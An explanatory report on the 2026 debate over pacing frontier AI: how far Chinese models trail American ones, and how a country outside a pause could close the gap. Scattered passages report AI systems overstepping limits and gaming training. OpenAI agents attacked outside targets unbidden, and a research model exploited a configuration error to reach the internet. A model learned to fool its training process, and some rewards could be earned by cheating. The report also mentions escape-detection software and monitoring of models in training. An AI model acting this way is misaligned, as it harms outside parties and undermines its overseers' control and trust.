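# How quickly a country outside a frontier AI pause could close the gap

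## What is an AI pause with a country left outside it?

An AI pause is a binding or voluntary halt to training AI models more capable than today's. A slowdown reduces the pace of that work without stopping it. Proposals for either usually concern frontier models, the few most capable general AI models at a given time. American companies make the best of these, and Chinese companies are some months behind. A holdout is a state that refuses to join a pause and keeps developing AI. It would catch up somewhat with the countries that had stopped, and American politicians and AI executives now argue openly about how much.

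On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that nobody had told them to attack. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside AI companies. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Coordination with authoritarian governments would come last, as far as that proves possible.

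The middle step, a slowdown among democracies, would leave China out by design. Amodei wrote that this slowdown will be "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes", a passage that Zilan Qian, a researcher at the AI governance centre GovAI, quotes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. If democracies slow by more than that lead, Amodei wrote, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible and wants Washington to keep its export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

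The White House and the leadership of the House of Representatives were unwilling to give up any of the US lead. President Trump said the next day that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, told CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development (Murphy, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, 2026). In Beijing, a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered a question about the essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (Los Angeles Times, *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development*, 2026).

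Amodei and Johnson both assume that a slowdown would shrink the lead and that China would go on as before, but they disagree on whether any of the lead is worth giving up. Neither says how big a lead would be enough, and when Qian asked that of people in Washington who wanted a larger one, nobody had a clear answer.

Two months earlier, on 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies had published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, so that the option would exist if the world came to need it. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprints the full text with its 1,224 signatories at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the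 letter. The signatories also named the obstacle to slowing down, which is the pressure on every company and every country not to do so alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), likened this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated.

A national government can solve that problem among its own companies by binding them all at once. It cannot bind companies in another country.

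### What a pause could stop

A developer needs compute, algorithms, data and people to make a frontier model. Compute is the computing power available to train, test and run AI models, which in practice comes from specialised chips in very large data centres. Anthropic calls it the most important ingredient, but the company also argues for keeping chips from China, so it has a stake in the claim. Algorithms are the training methods, which determine how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The people are the researchers and engineers who find those methods and make them work at scale.

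A large national stock of raw data helps China less than it might appear to, although commentators often list data among its advantages. Developers first pre-train a model on an enormous body of text, then improve it in post-training with specialised tasks and feedback. Qian points out that American and Chinese labs pre-train on largely the same material, most of it from the Western internet, because only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese and platforms such as WeChat keep crawlers out. Post-training has also become a much larger part of development. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 5% of their compute for post-training and 67% for pre-training in early 2024. The firm projects 55% and 7% for late 2026. The industry that supplies specialised data for post-training is much further along in the United States, and Chinese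 labs still buy some of that data.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it is short of the advanced chips needed to turn that power into useful compute.

A government could aim a pause at different parts of this process. The most obvious target is the large training run that produces a new frontier model. If a rule banned these runs but allowed small experiments, researchers would keep improving their algorithms, and the paused companies would restart from a better position than they stopped in. A rule that also covered experiments would halt progress more completely but require a greater sacrifice. Governments could also restrict the use of AI systems to automate AI research, the practice that worries Amodei most.

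Limits on chip purchases would work more slowly. They would have little effect on the models of the next few months, but would substantially reduce the compute a company had when it resumed development.

Companies could also keep training new models but delay their public release to allow more testing. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an analysis in the newsletter ChinaTalk, does not count this as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies. It also suggests that American regulation is heading this way. A long release delay and a real halt would look similar from outside for a while, but they would affect the US lead very differently, because the American frontier would keep moving during a release delay.

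Amodei proposes a slowdown, not a pause. He writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" and that companies should take enough time to make their models safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so.

### Who could be a holdout

Any state can decline to sign an agreement, but a holdout matters only if it has the means to train models near the frontier. Of the four ingredients this requires, compute is the easiest to count. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research institute Epoch AI describes the United States and China as far ahead of everyone else. Its import records, together with data on domestic chip production, give each country's share of the compute delivered since 2022. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) adds up the performance of known AI supercomputers by location, and *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and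 decarbonization* (2026) projects the electrical capacity of AI data centres.

| Estimate | What it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers* | Performance of AI supercomputers in each country, March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Epoch AI | AI compute that has ended up in each country since 2022, including chips China makes itself | 72% | about 10% |
| *AI climate trajectories* | Power capacity of AI data centres, projected for 2030 | 73% | about 5% |

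Estimates of China's share of AI computing power depend on the method. Counting chips by owner instead of by location gives one of the lowest values. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips, which might be numerous. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses the same Epoch database but measures gigawatts of power, and puts the share at about 11%. Part of the difference probably comes from China's less efficient chips, which use more electricity for the same work. China comes second on every count, with between a fourteenth and a fifth of the American share.

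Every other country is much further behind. The United Kingdom, third in the 2030 projection, would have 1.4 gigawatts, compared with 35.3 in the United States. Unlike the other candidates, China also has an industry that already trains competitive models with its own staff. Dean Ball, who works on long-range strategy at OpenAI and signed the July letter, thought an agreement could begin with the United States and China alone.

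Several smaller states plan very large data centres. Europe 2031 lists announcements of 5 gigawatts in the United Arab Emirates, 5 in India, 4 in South Korea and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia, and with Canada and Brazil the total comes to almost 24. These plans are weak evidence that a country could become a holdout, because a country may host a data centre without controlling it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* notes that a machine's owner may have its headquarters in another country and that customers elsewhere can use the machine through the cloud. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (2025) reviewed 775 data centre projects outside the United States. Operators that were neither American nor Chinese, or that the review could not identify, accounted for 44% of the investment in AI projects, and Chinese operators for almost none, which leaves more than half for American companies.

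An American law that bound those companies could also cover their machines abroad. A host government might seize the hardware, which would be a serious breach, but it would still lack the algorithms, specialised data and staff to train a frontier model. It would also have to replace the chips in a market that American export rules largely govern. The more worrying possibility is that the host rents the machines to a capable holdout, which would add to China's total compute rather than make the host a separate contender.

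The United States could itself be the country outside. Trump's and Johnson's statements in September make it a real possibility that other governments will agree on limits Washington rejects. Unlike China, which could use a pause to catch up with American companies, the United States would have no gap to close, because its companies already have the best models and most of the compute. The frontier would keep moving at close to its present speed, and the countries that had paused would fall further behind. They would gain little safety, because American companies would still build the models they feared.

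### The assumption that the holdout keeps its speed

Most estimates of how a pause would affect the lead assume that the paused side stops completely while the country outside continues at its old pace. If Chinese models are about seven months behind, as ChinaTalk reports from Epoch AI's work, a complete halt of seven months would bring the two sides level. Amodei writes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels would greatly reduce the danger. Under his own rule, a seven-month lead would not allow even one extra year unless the lead grows first, China joins the pause, or China slows down for some other reason.

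A country outside the pause might well slow down too. Chinese labs save a great deal of effort by following close behind American ones. They train on the outputs of stronger American models (distillation) and pick up methods that American labs have already shown to work. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist riding in the leader's slipstream, who loses the shelter if the leader brakes. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project for slowing American development, counts this as a benefit of the US acting alone, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown is more compatible with keeping the lead than many people think. The argument is plausible, but its strength depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying, and the estimates of that rest on thin evidence.

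China might also choose to go slower. The head of its Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks, the Los Angeles Times reported, and Xi Jinping has proposed a global framework for governing AI. But official statements like these are easy to make, and Chinese officials see a contradiction in the American position. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, describing Beijing's view, asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington keeps restricting China's access to compute.

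A country outside the pause could also speed up. Its government might put far more money and chips into its labs after seeing its rival stop. Researchers might leave paused companies for ones that were still building, although Qian doubts that this could change much during a slowdown, since Chinese researchers in the United States have mostly stayed there and Chinese labs pay roughly an eighth as much. Most importantly, AI systems might begin to speed up the country's own AI development, the possibility that first alarmed Amodei. He believes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026 because AI systems now help to build the next generation. If the country reached the same point during a pause, a forecast that extended its past progress in a straight line would overestimate how long it needed to catch up.

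## How far behind the best American models is China today?

On broad tests of capability, the best Chinese models are about half a year behind the best American ones. Estimates published in 2026 range from about five weeks to nine months. They differ because evaluators use different tests, some compare scores without converting them into a time gap, and "months behind" can mean two things.

### Two ways to count the months

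The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the follower's current capability, and past results are enough to work it out. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. It is a forecast, because it depends on how fast the follower improves from here, and it matters more if the leader is about to stop improving.

Suppose the leader is G points ahead on some capability scale and gains a points a year, while the follower gains b points a year. The backward-looking gap, or how long ago the leader had the follower's present score, is G ÷ a years. The forward-looking gap, or how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present score, is G ÷ b years. If the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 15 a year while the follower gains 10, the backward-looking gap is 4.8 months and the forward-looking gap is 7.2 months. The two gaps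 are equal only when both sides improve at the same rate.

The gap is hard to measure exactly because companies release models every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model almost never has exactly the same score as an American one. An evaluator can compare the Chinese model's release date with those of the American models that scored just above and just below it, which gives a range. An evaluator can also draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. Trend lines depend less on the timing of a single release, but they hide sudden changes of pace.

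### The Epoch index and Kimi K3

Either method needs a single scale. Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, mostly give a score between 0 and 100%, and five extra points on an easy benchmark mean less than five on a hard one. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles this with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. As the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, each model has a capability θ. Each benchmark has a difficulty d, the capability at which a model scores 50%, and a slope k, which determines how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is σ(k(θ − d)), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

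Epoch finds the values of θ, d and k that best reproduce all the scores it has collected. This method doesn't require choosing a weight for each benchmark, and it works even if a model hasn't taken every test. Anthropic now uses its own version. On Anthropic's scale, GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, has a difficulty of just under 130. Claude 3 Opus has a capability slightly below that, so its predicted score is a little under 50%. Its actual score was 50.4%.

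By this index, according to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. The gap has ranged from four to fourteen months.

Epoch AI (2026) also compares open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Since January 2026 they have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months and 8 ECI points. Eight points is a large gap for a four-month lag because the frontier rose unusually fast in the winter of 2025–26. By comparison, OpenAI took more than eight months to gain about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

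Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026, a level that an American model, Gemini 3 Pro, had passed five months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro came out in the same week and scored 159.4. Moonshot's models had been gaining about 14 points a year, so at that rate the company would need almost seven months to match GPT-5.5 Pro, which is longer than the five-month lag.

Moonshot released a much larger model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026, and people began to argue again that China had caught up. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Epoch had no ECI score for it yet, so scaling01 estimated a score of 155.5 from results that Epoch and Moonshot had published. That falls between the scores of GPT-5.3 Codex (released on 5 February) and GPT-5.4 Pro (5 March), which gives a backward-looking gap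 of 4.4 to 5.3 months. The trend lines give 6.1 months.

The estimate is preliminary, with a 90% confidence interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's scores for American models, that interval runs from GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, to GPT-5.5, released in April 2026. The uncertainty in the score alone therefore means the gap could be anywhere from about three to seven months.

scaling01 estimated the forward-looking gap by projecting when a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026. Mythos Preview's ECI score of 161 is also an estimate, converted from Anthropic's version of the index. The trend line through the best Chinese models reaches 161 on 7 March 2027, eleven months after the launch. The trend line for Moonshot's models alone reaches it on 23 December 2026, after 8.6 months, and the one for Z.ai, another Chinese company, reaches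 it about a week later.

These projected gaps are measured from the launch of Mythos Preview, more than three months before Kimi K3 appeared. Counted from Kimi K3, the remaining wait was five to eight months. The projections also assume that Chinese labs keep improving at their past rate. On the same trend lines, Anthropic was gaining 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot. If these trends continued, the Chinese labs would not catch Anthropic.

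### Why some measures show near parity

Other measures put Chinese models almost level with the best American ones. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular ranking by a company that tests AI models, placed Kimi K3 third in July, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 found that the backward-looking gap on that index was only 1.2 to 1.6 months and projected that the trend lines would cross in late 2027.

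In October, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst compared the best scores on LiveBench, another collection of tests. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) puts the gap at 3%, down from about 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Stanford's AI Index Report found that the top American model led by 2.7% on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the Stanford report suggests that China has largely erased the American advantage.

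A percentage difference in scores does not convert directly into a time lag. Scores cannot go above 100%, so once the leading models get close to that, a model that is far less capable can score almost the same. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), shows this effect. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview 99.5%. On PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. The two models will look nearly equal on an index that gives a lot of weight to tests like the mathematics set.

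The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, so scaling01 treats it as a measure of everyday usefulness. Arena measures which answers people prefer, and for ordinary requests they may like a slightly weaker model's answers just as much. Even on LiveBench, where the top scores were close, only three of the best fifteen models were Chinese.

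Developers can also train their models towards public tests. In the spring, DeepSeek's technical report showed its V4 Pro model on par with American models that were about two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks chosen in advance, two of which the developers could not have trained on, and found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. V4 Pro scored 44% on PortBench, against 78% for GPT-5.5. The scores were closer on SWE-Bench Verified, a widely used public set of programming problems, at 74% against 81%.

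This is the strongest evidence that developers' own results understate the gap, because CAISI tested the same model on both kinds of benchmark. CAISI has a stake in the result, since it is part of the Department of Commerce, which administers the export controls on China. But Epoch, an independent institute, finds a similar gap.

Chinese models can still nearly match American ones in a particular skill. In scaling01's judgement, Kimi K3 was comparable to current American models at programming. On KernelBench, which tests how well a model writes the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, it was at the frontier together with Claude Fable 5. Writing such code well speeds up AI research, so China could be closer in the work that matters most for catching up than an average over many subjects suggests.

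### Government tests of cyber skills

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models on hacking since 2023. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), it gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks, some for beginners and some for people with more than ten years' experience. For each open-weight model, it then looked for an older closed model with a similar success rate. It also ran the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

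UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind in hacking ability. The gap had narrowed from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. UK AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open-weight models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

Those two models had matched American models from before April 2026. In that month Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had measured, and the institute warned that its results could not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a first indication, using ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 scored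 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, both significantly below the newest American models.

Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running code of the attacker's choice on the target machine, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models finished it in six and seven of ten.

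UK AISI and CAISI ran only a small selection of tests, and the simulated network had no defenders. They also switched off the American models' safeguards against misuse, so the results compare what the models can do at their best, not what the public can get from them. The differences are still large, and they show why a backward-looking gap can mislead. A follower may be only a few months behind by date when the leader has just made a jump that the follower doesn't yet know how to repeat.

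The results for three Chinese models show how much the answer depends on the test:

| Chinese model | Test | Closest American models | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI's 70 cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
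| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | UK AISI's 70 cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3 | ECI, estimated by scaling01 | GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |

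### Models that companies have not released

All these gaps run from one release date to another, but companies have their models before they release them. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it launched to selected organisations on 7 April. The wider public had to wait until 9 June, fifteen weeks after Anthropic's staff got access, for Claude Fable 5, which has almost the same ECI score.

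The forward-looking gap to Mythos Preview grows from 8.6–11 months to 10–12.4 months if it is measured from 24 February instead of April. scaling01 kept the April date because the February version may have differed from the one Anthropic launched, and because nobody outside the companies knows when the other models were ready.

Chinese companies also have models before they release them, so the backward-looking gap should be corrected only by the difference between the American and Chinese release delays. Chinese labs are said to release quickly, and scaling01 guesses that the more thorough safety testing in American labs could add about a month to the lead. If American models were typically ready six weeks before release and Chinese ones were released as soon as they were ready, Kimi K3 would have been about six or seven months behind instead of four or five.

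There is little evidence about how long Chinese labs wait before releasing their models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good". Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai compete for users partly by publishing strong models, which gives them a reason to release them quickly, but a secret government project would have no such reason.

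China can also appear to catch up when American labs take longer to release their models, even if nothing has changed inside the labs. In July scaling01 suspected that this had happened with Kimi K3. scaling01 thought OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their best models because the law on releasing models with dangerous capabilities was unclear, and that their next generation had probably finished training. That was a guess, although the American gains later in the year fit it. A pause that delayed only public releases would shrink the measured gap in the same way.

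### The gap at the end of 2026

By late November, the Artificial Analysis index no longer showed near parity. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Part of the change came from tests recently added to the index on which Chinese models do slightly worse, including one for how often a model makes things up. The rest came from a run of stronger American releases.

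The article also cites an Epoch AI finding that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Both models had newer rivals by then, and the article assumes that the release of Fable 5.2 had widened the gap. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (2026) gives a similar estimate, that China's best models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier. These most recent general comparisons are close to Epoch's seven-month average since 2023. The narrowing people noticed in the summer had mostly disappeared.

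In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described Chinese models as "near-frontier" and attributed much of their apparent progress to copying from American models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that copying is not the main explanation. Qian argues that many Americans still judge China by the shock of DeepSeek's success in early 2025 and give little weight to evaluations that repeatedly show it months behind.

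The nine-month estimate comes from a Tom's Hardware article, which suggests that the gap could grow that large if American companies' new defences against distillation slow the Chinese labs further. The article starts from Mozilla's September estimate that open-weight models were three to six months behind the frontier, but does not explain how it arrived at nine months.

Chinese labs show some signs of slowing down. Washington has tightened the rules on renting American chips in Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is reportedly finding it harder to learn from American models. If these reports are right, the forward-looking gap has already grown, because it depends on how fast Chinese labs improve from now on. The backward-looking gap will reflect the change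 only when their next models come out.

An early check on the summer's trend lines is due soon, since they project that Moonshot and Z.ai will both match Mythos Preview in the last days of December 2026. Late in the year, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model of that standard within months.

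## Which lead would a pause use up?

A pause on training would directly use up the model lead, which is the gap in months between the best American and the best Chinese models. The United States also has a compute lead, because it has many more AI chips than China and adds more every year. Its developers have resumption capacity too, which is how fast they could advance once a pause ended, given their chips, staff, data and unreleased models.

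Amodei worries about China catching up on more than one of these leads. His warning that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down too much is about the lead in models, as is his November remark that American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models", which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. His case for export controls is about the lead in compute.

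Lennart Heim, in *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, predicted in 2025 that Chinese models would probably catch up that year and that this would matter less than people expected. Heim, who led research on compute at a centre of the think tank RAND, noted that even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with far fewer chips can concentrate them on one model. But it cannot run as many copies of the model, try as many research ideas or support as many AI companies. Heim put the American advantage in compute at roughly ten to one and argued that the United States could therefore run about ten times as many AI "workers".

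Chinese models did not catch up on Epoch's index, so that part of the prediction was wrong, but the reasoning about compute doesn't depend on it. That reasoning is less reassuring about dangerous capabilities, because a state that wants a model to break into foreign networks may not need to run many copies.

### A worked case

In the earlier example, the leader is 6 points ahead and gains 15 points a year while the holdout gains 10. Suppose the leader pauses when its best model scores 160 and the holdout's scores 154. The leader has 10 units of compute, the holdout has 1, and both double their stock every year. These are round numbers for illustration, not estimates.

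After 7.2 months the model lead is gone. What remains of the compute lead depends on whether the paused country went on adding chips.

| | Start of pause | After 7.2 months, chips still arriving | After 7.2 months, no new chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model, paused country | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Best model, holdout | 154 | 160 | 160 |
| Compute, paused country | 10 | 15.2 | 10 |
| Compute, holdout | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
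| Ratio of compute | 10 to 1 | 10 to 1 | 6.6 to 1 |

A pause on training alone does not change the compute lead. If the pause also stops chip purchases, the compute lead shrinks by about a third, and the country outside the pause would need 3.3 years to catch up on compute.

Once the paused country restarts, it gains 5 points a year on the holdout, so it would need 14.4 months to rebuild its original 6-point lead, twice as long as the pause. A country far ahead on compute can therefore take a long time to regain its model lead if the extra compute speeds up its progress only somewhat.

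The paused country would recover faster if researchers had improved their methods during the pause. If those improvements were worth 3 points at the restart, it would need only 7.2 months to regain the rest of its lead. The holdout might also slow down after catching up, since it would no longer have a stronger model to copy. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, especially if the question is whether China would go on to push the frontier far itself. If the holdout gained only 5 points a year at the frontier, the paused country would rebuild its whole lead in 7.2 months.

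### What a paused developer keeps

A ban on training would leave companies with all their chips, and they could still earn money by running existing models for customers (inference). The AI Futures Project suggests that a government could enforce a simple pause by requiring companies to use all their compute for inference. Any chips that customers did not need would sit idle.

Builders would also carry on with data centres already under construction unless the rule covered them, so the compute lead could grow during the pause. The AI Futures Project lists the supply of compute as a separate target for regulation, alongside training, research and releases.

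Companies would also keep the models they had finished but not released. ChinaTalk estimates that these add about two months to Epoch's figure for the lead. A holdout that had matched the best released American model might therefore still be about two months behind the best unreleased one.

Training code, records of past experiments and saved copies of partly trained models would survive too. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company saw in February that Mythos Preview was learning to fool its training process, and it resumed training from a copy saved before the problem, losing three days of training. A developer can restart a halted run in the same way, but after a long pause it would probably prefer to begin a new run with more chips and better methods.

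These assets are worth less if the holdout can steal them. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined state, so China might obtain a very capable model soon after an American company trained it. A company that used a pause to improve its security could end up with a larger lead at higher levels of capability than one that raced ahead.

### What it may lose

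Revenue is the most obvious risk, because companies buy their chips with money from customers and investors. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that sales surged after OpenAI launched GPT-6 in September, but users had mixed reactions to GPT-6.2. By the end of November, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast.

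OpenAI has also promised to buy about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its present revenue. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough for about eight months of payments at that rate. The payments are unlikely to be even, but OpenAI is clearly counting on its revenue growing a great deal.

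This is limited evidence that a pause would stop chip purchases. OpenAI was also competing with Anthropic, which had moved ahead in coding tools. In a pause that bound every American company, customers would have no better American model to switch to. They might still spend less than investors had hoped, and a holdout that had caught up could start to attract them.

Staff are less likely to leave if no American competitor is still training, and many would stay and do other work. During its present delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). They could return to their old jobs fairly easily after a few weeks. After a few years, their experience of training the largest models would be out of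 date, and new staff would have none. Nobody has measured how quickly this know-how fades.

Suppliers could be harder to win back. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle both rely on OpenAI as a major customer. If orders fell for a long time, suppliers might cancel factories and data centres that take years to build. A pause that froze chip purchases would cause such a fall directly, so it could limit the paused country's compute well after the pause ended.

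### Chips that accumulate during a pause

If training stops but chip deliveries continue, developers will restart with far more compute than they had when they stopped. The AI Futures Project calls this excess compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could lead to extremely fast progress once an international agreement broke down. If only one country paused, the accumulated chips would help it regain its model lead. They could also undo part of the pause's safety benefit, because capabilities might rise fastest just after the restart.

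After a pause, a country can train on the chips it added in the meantime, but it cannot recover the hours its chips spent idle or answering customers' questions. If its chips double during a one-year pause, it restarts with twice as many as before, the same number it would have had without the pause. The extra chips alone would therefore bring it back towards its old path, not beyond it.

A developer could move faster than that if it changed how it used its chips. One of the AI Futures Project's milder proposals would require companies to spend 70% of their compute on customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for improving capabilities. A company that raised this share to 50% when the rule ended would immediately have ten times as much compute for capability research, or twenty times as much if its chips had doubled while the rule was in force. It might also have generated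 training data in advance, and its engineers would have kept making models more efficient to run. The effect would be strongest if AI systems did much of the research, since extra chips would then provide extra researchers.

The strongest argument against a very large jump is that returns to compute diminish. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability needs a multiple of the compute the previous step needed. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that sixteen times as much compute is worth a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. On that estimate, a country that paused for a year and doubled its chips would regain only about three of the twelve months from the extra chips. But the estimate is based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, so it may be too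 low for a period in which AI systems do most of the research.

The jump would also take time, because developers must train and test new models and cannot take chips away from paying customers all at once. The AI Futures Project considers the build-up a smaller problem for a pause in the United States alone, which it thinks could gain about a year at most. No frontier developer has restarted after a long halt with a much larger stock of chips, so the size of the jump is still theoretical.

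### How developers restarted in 2026

Short interruptions offer some evidence of how quickly work can restart. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI model host Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the part of post-training in which a model improves by trial and error on scored tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a gradual restart, in which staff checked each type of work separately and safety research had priority in moving to the more secure systems.

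OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), but was still delaying some smaller experiments on 1 September. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller-scale training, other research and customer products had continued during the halt. OpenAI still released a new flagship model, GPT-6, in September.

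The restart brought new, ongoing monitoring of models in training and testing, which OpenAI estimates uses about 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. If OpenAI's total compute stayed fixed, it could do about a sixth less of that work than before. That would slow OpenAI down, but the loss is small compared with a tenfold lead in compute.

Anthropic paused its riskier training environments, the simulated tasks used in reinforcement learning, for several weeks in the summer. Most of this training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments were still waiting for staff review, and others needed a newer version of the software that detects escape attempts. Anthropic had already frozen all changes to its environments for about a month in April to rebuild the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could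 earn by cheating, and brought them back only after fixing them. A developer can evidently use a pause to improve its training system, which may speed up its work after the restart.

OpenAI's September pause was shorter, though it also covered staff use of frontier models. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, repaired the flaws they found and barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

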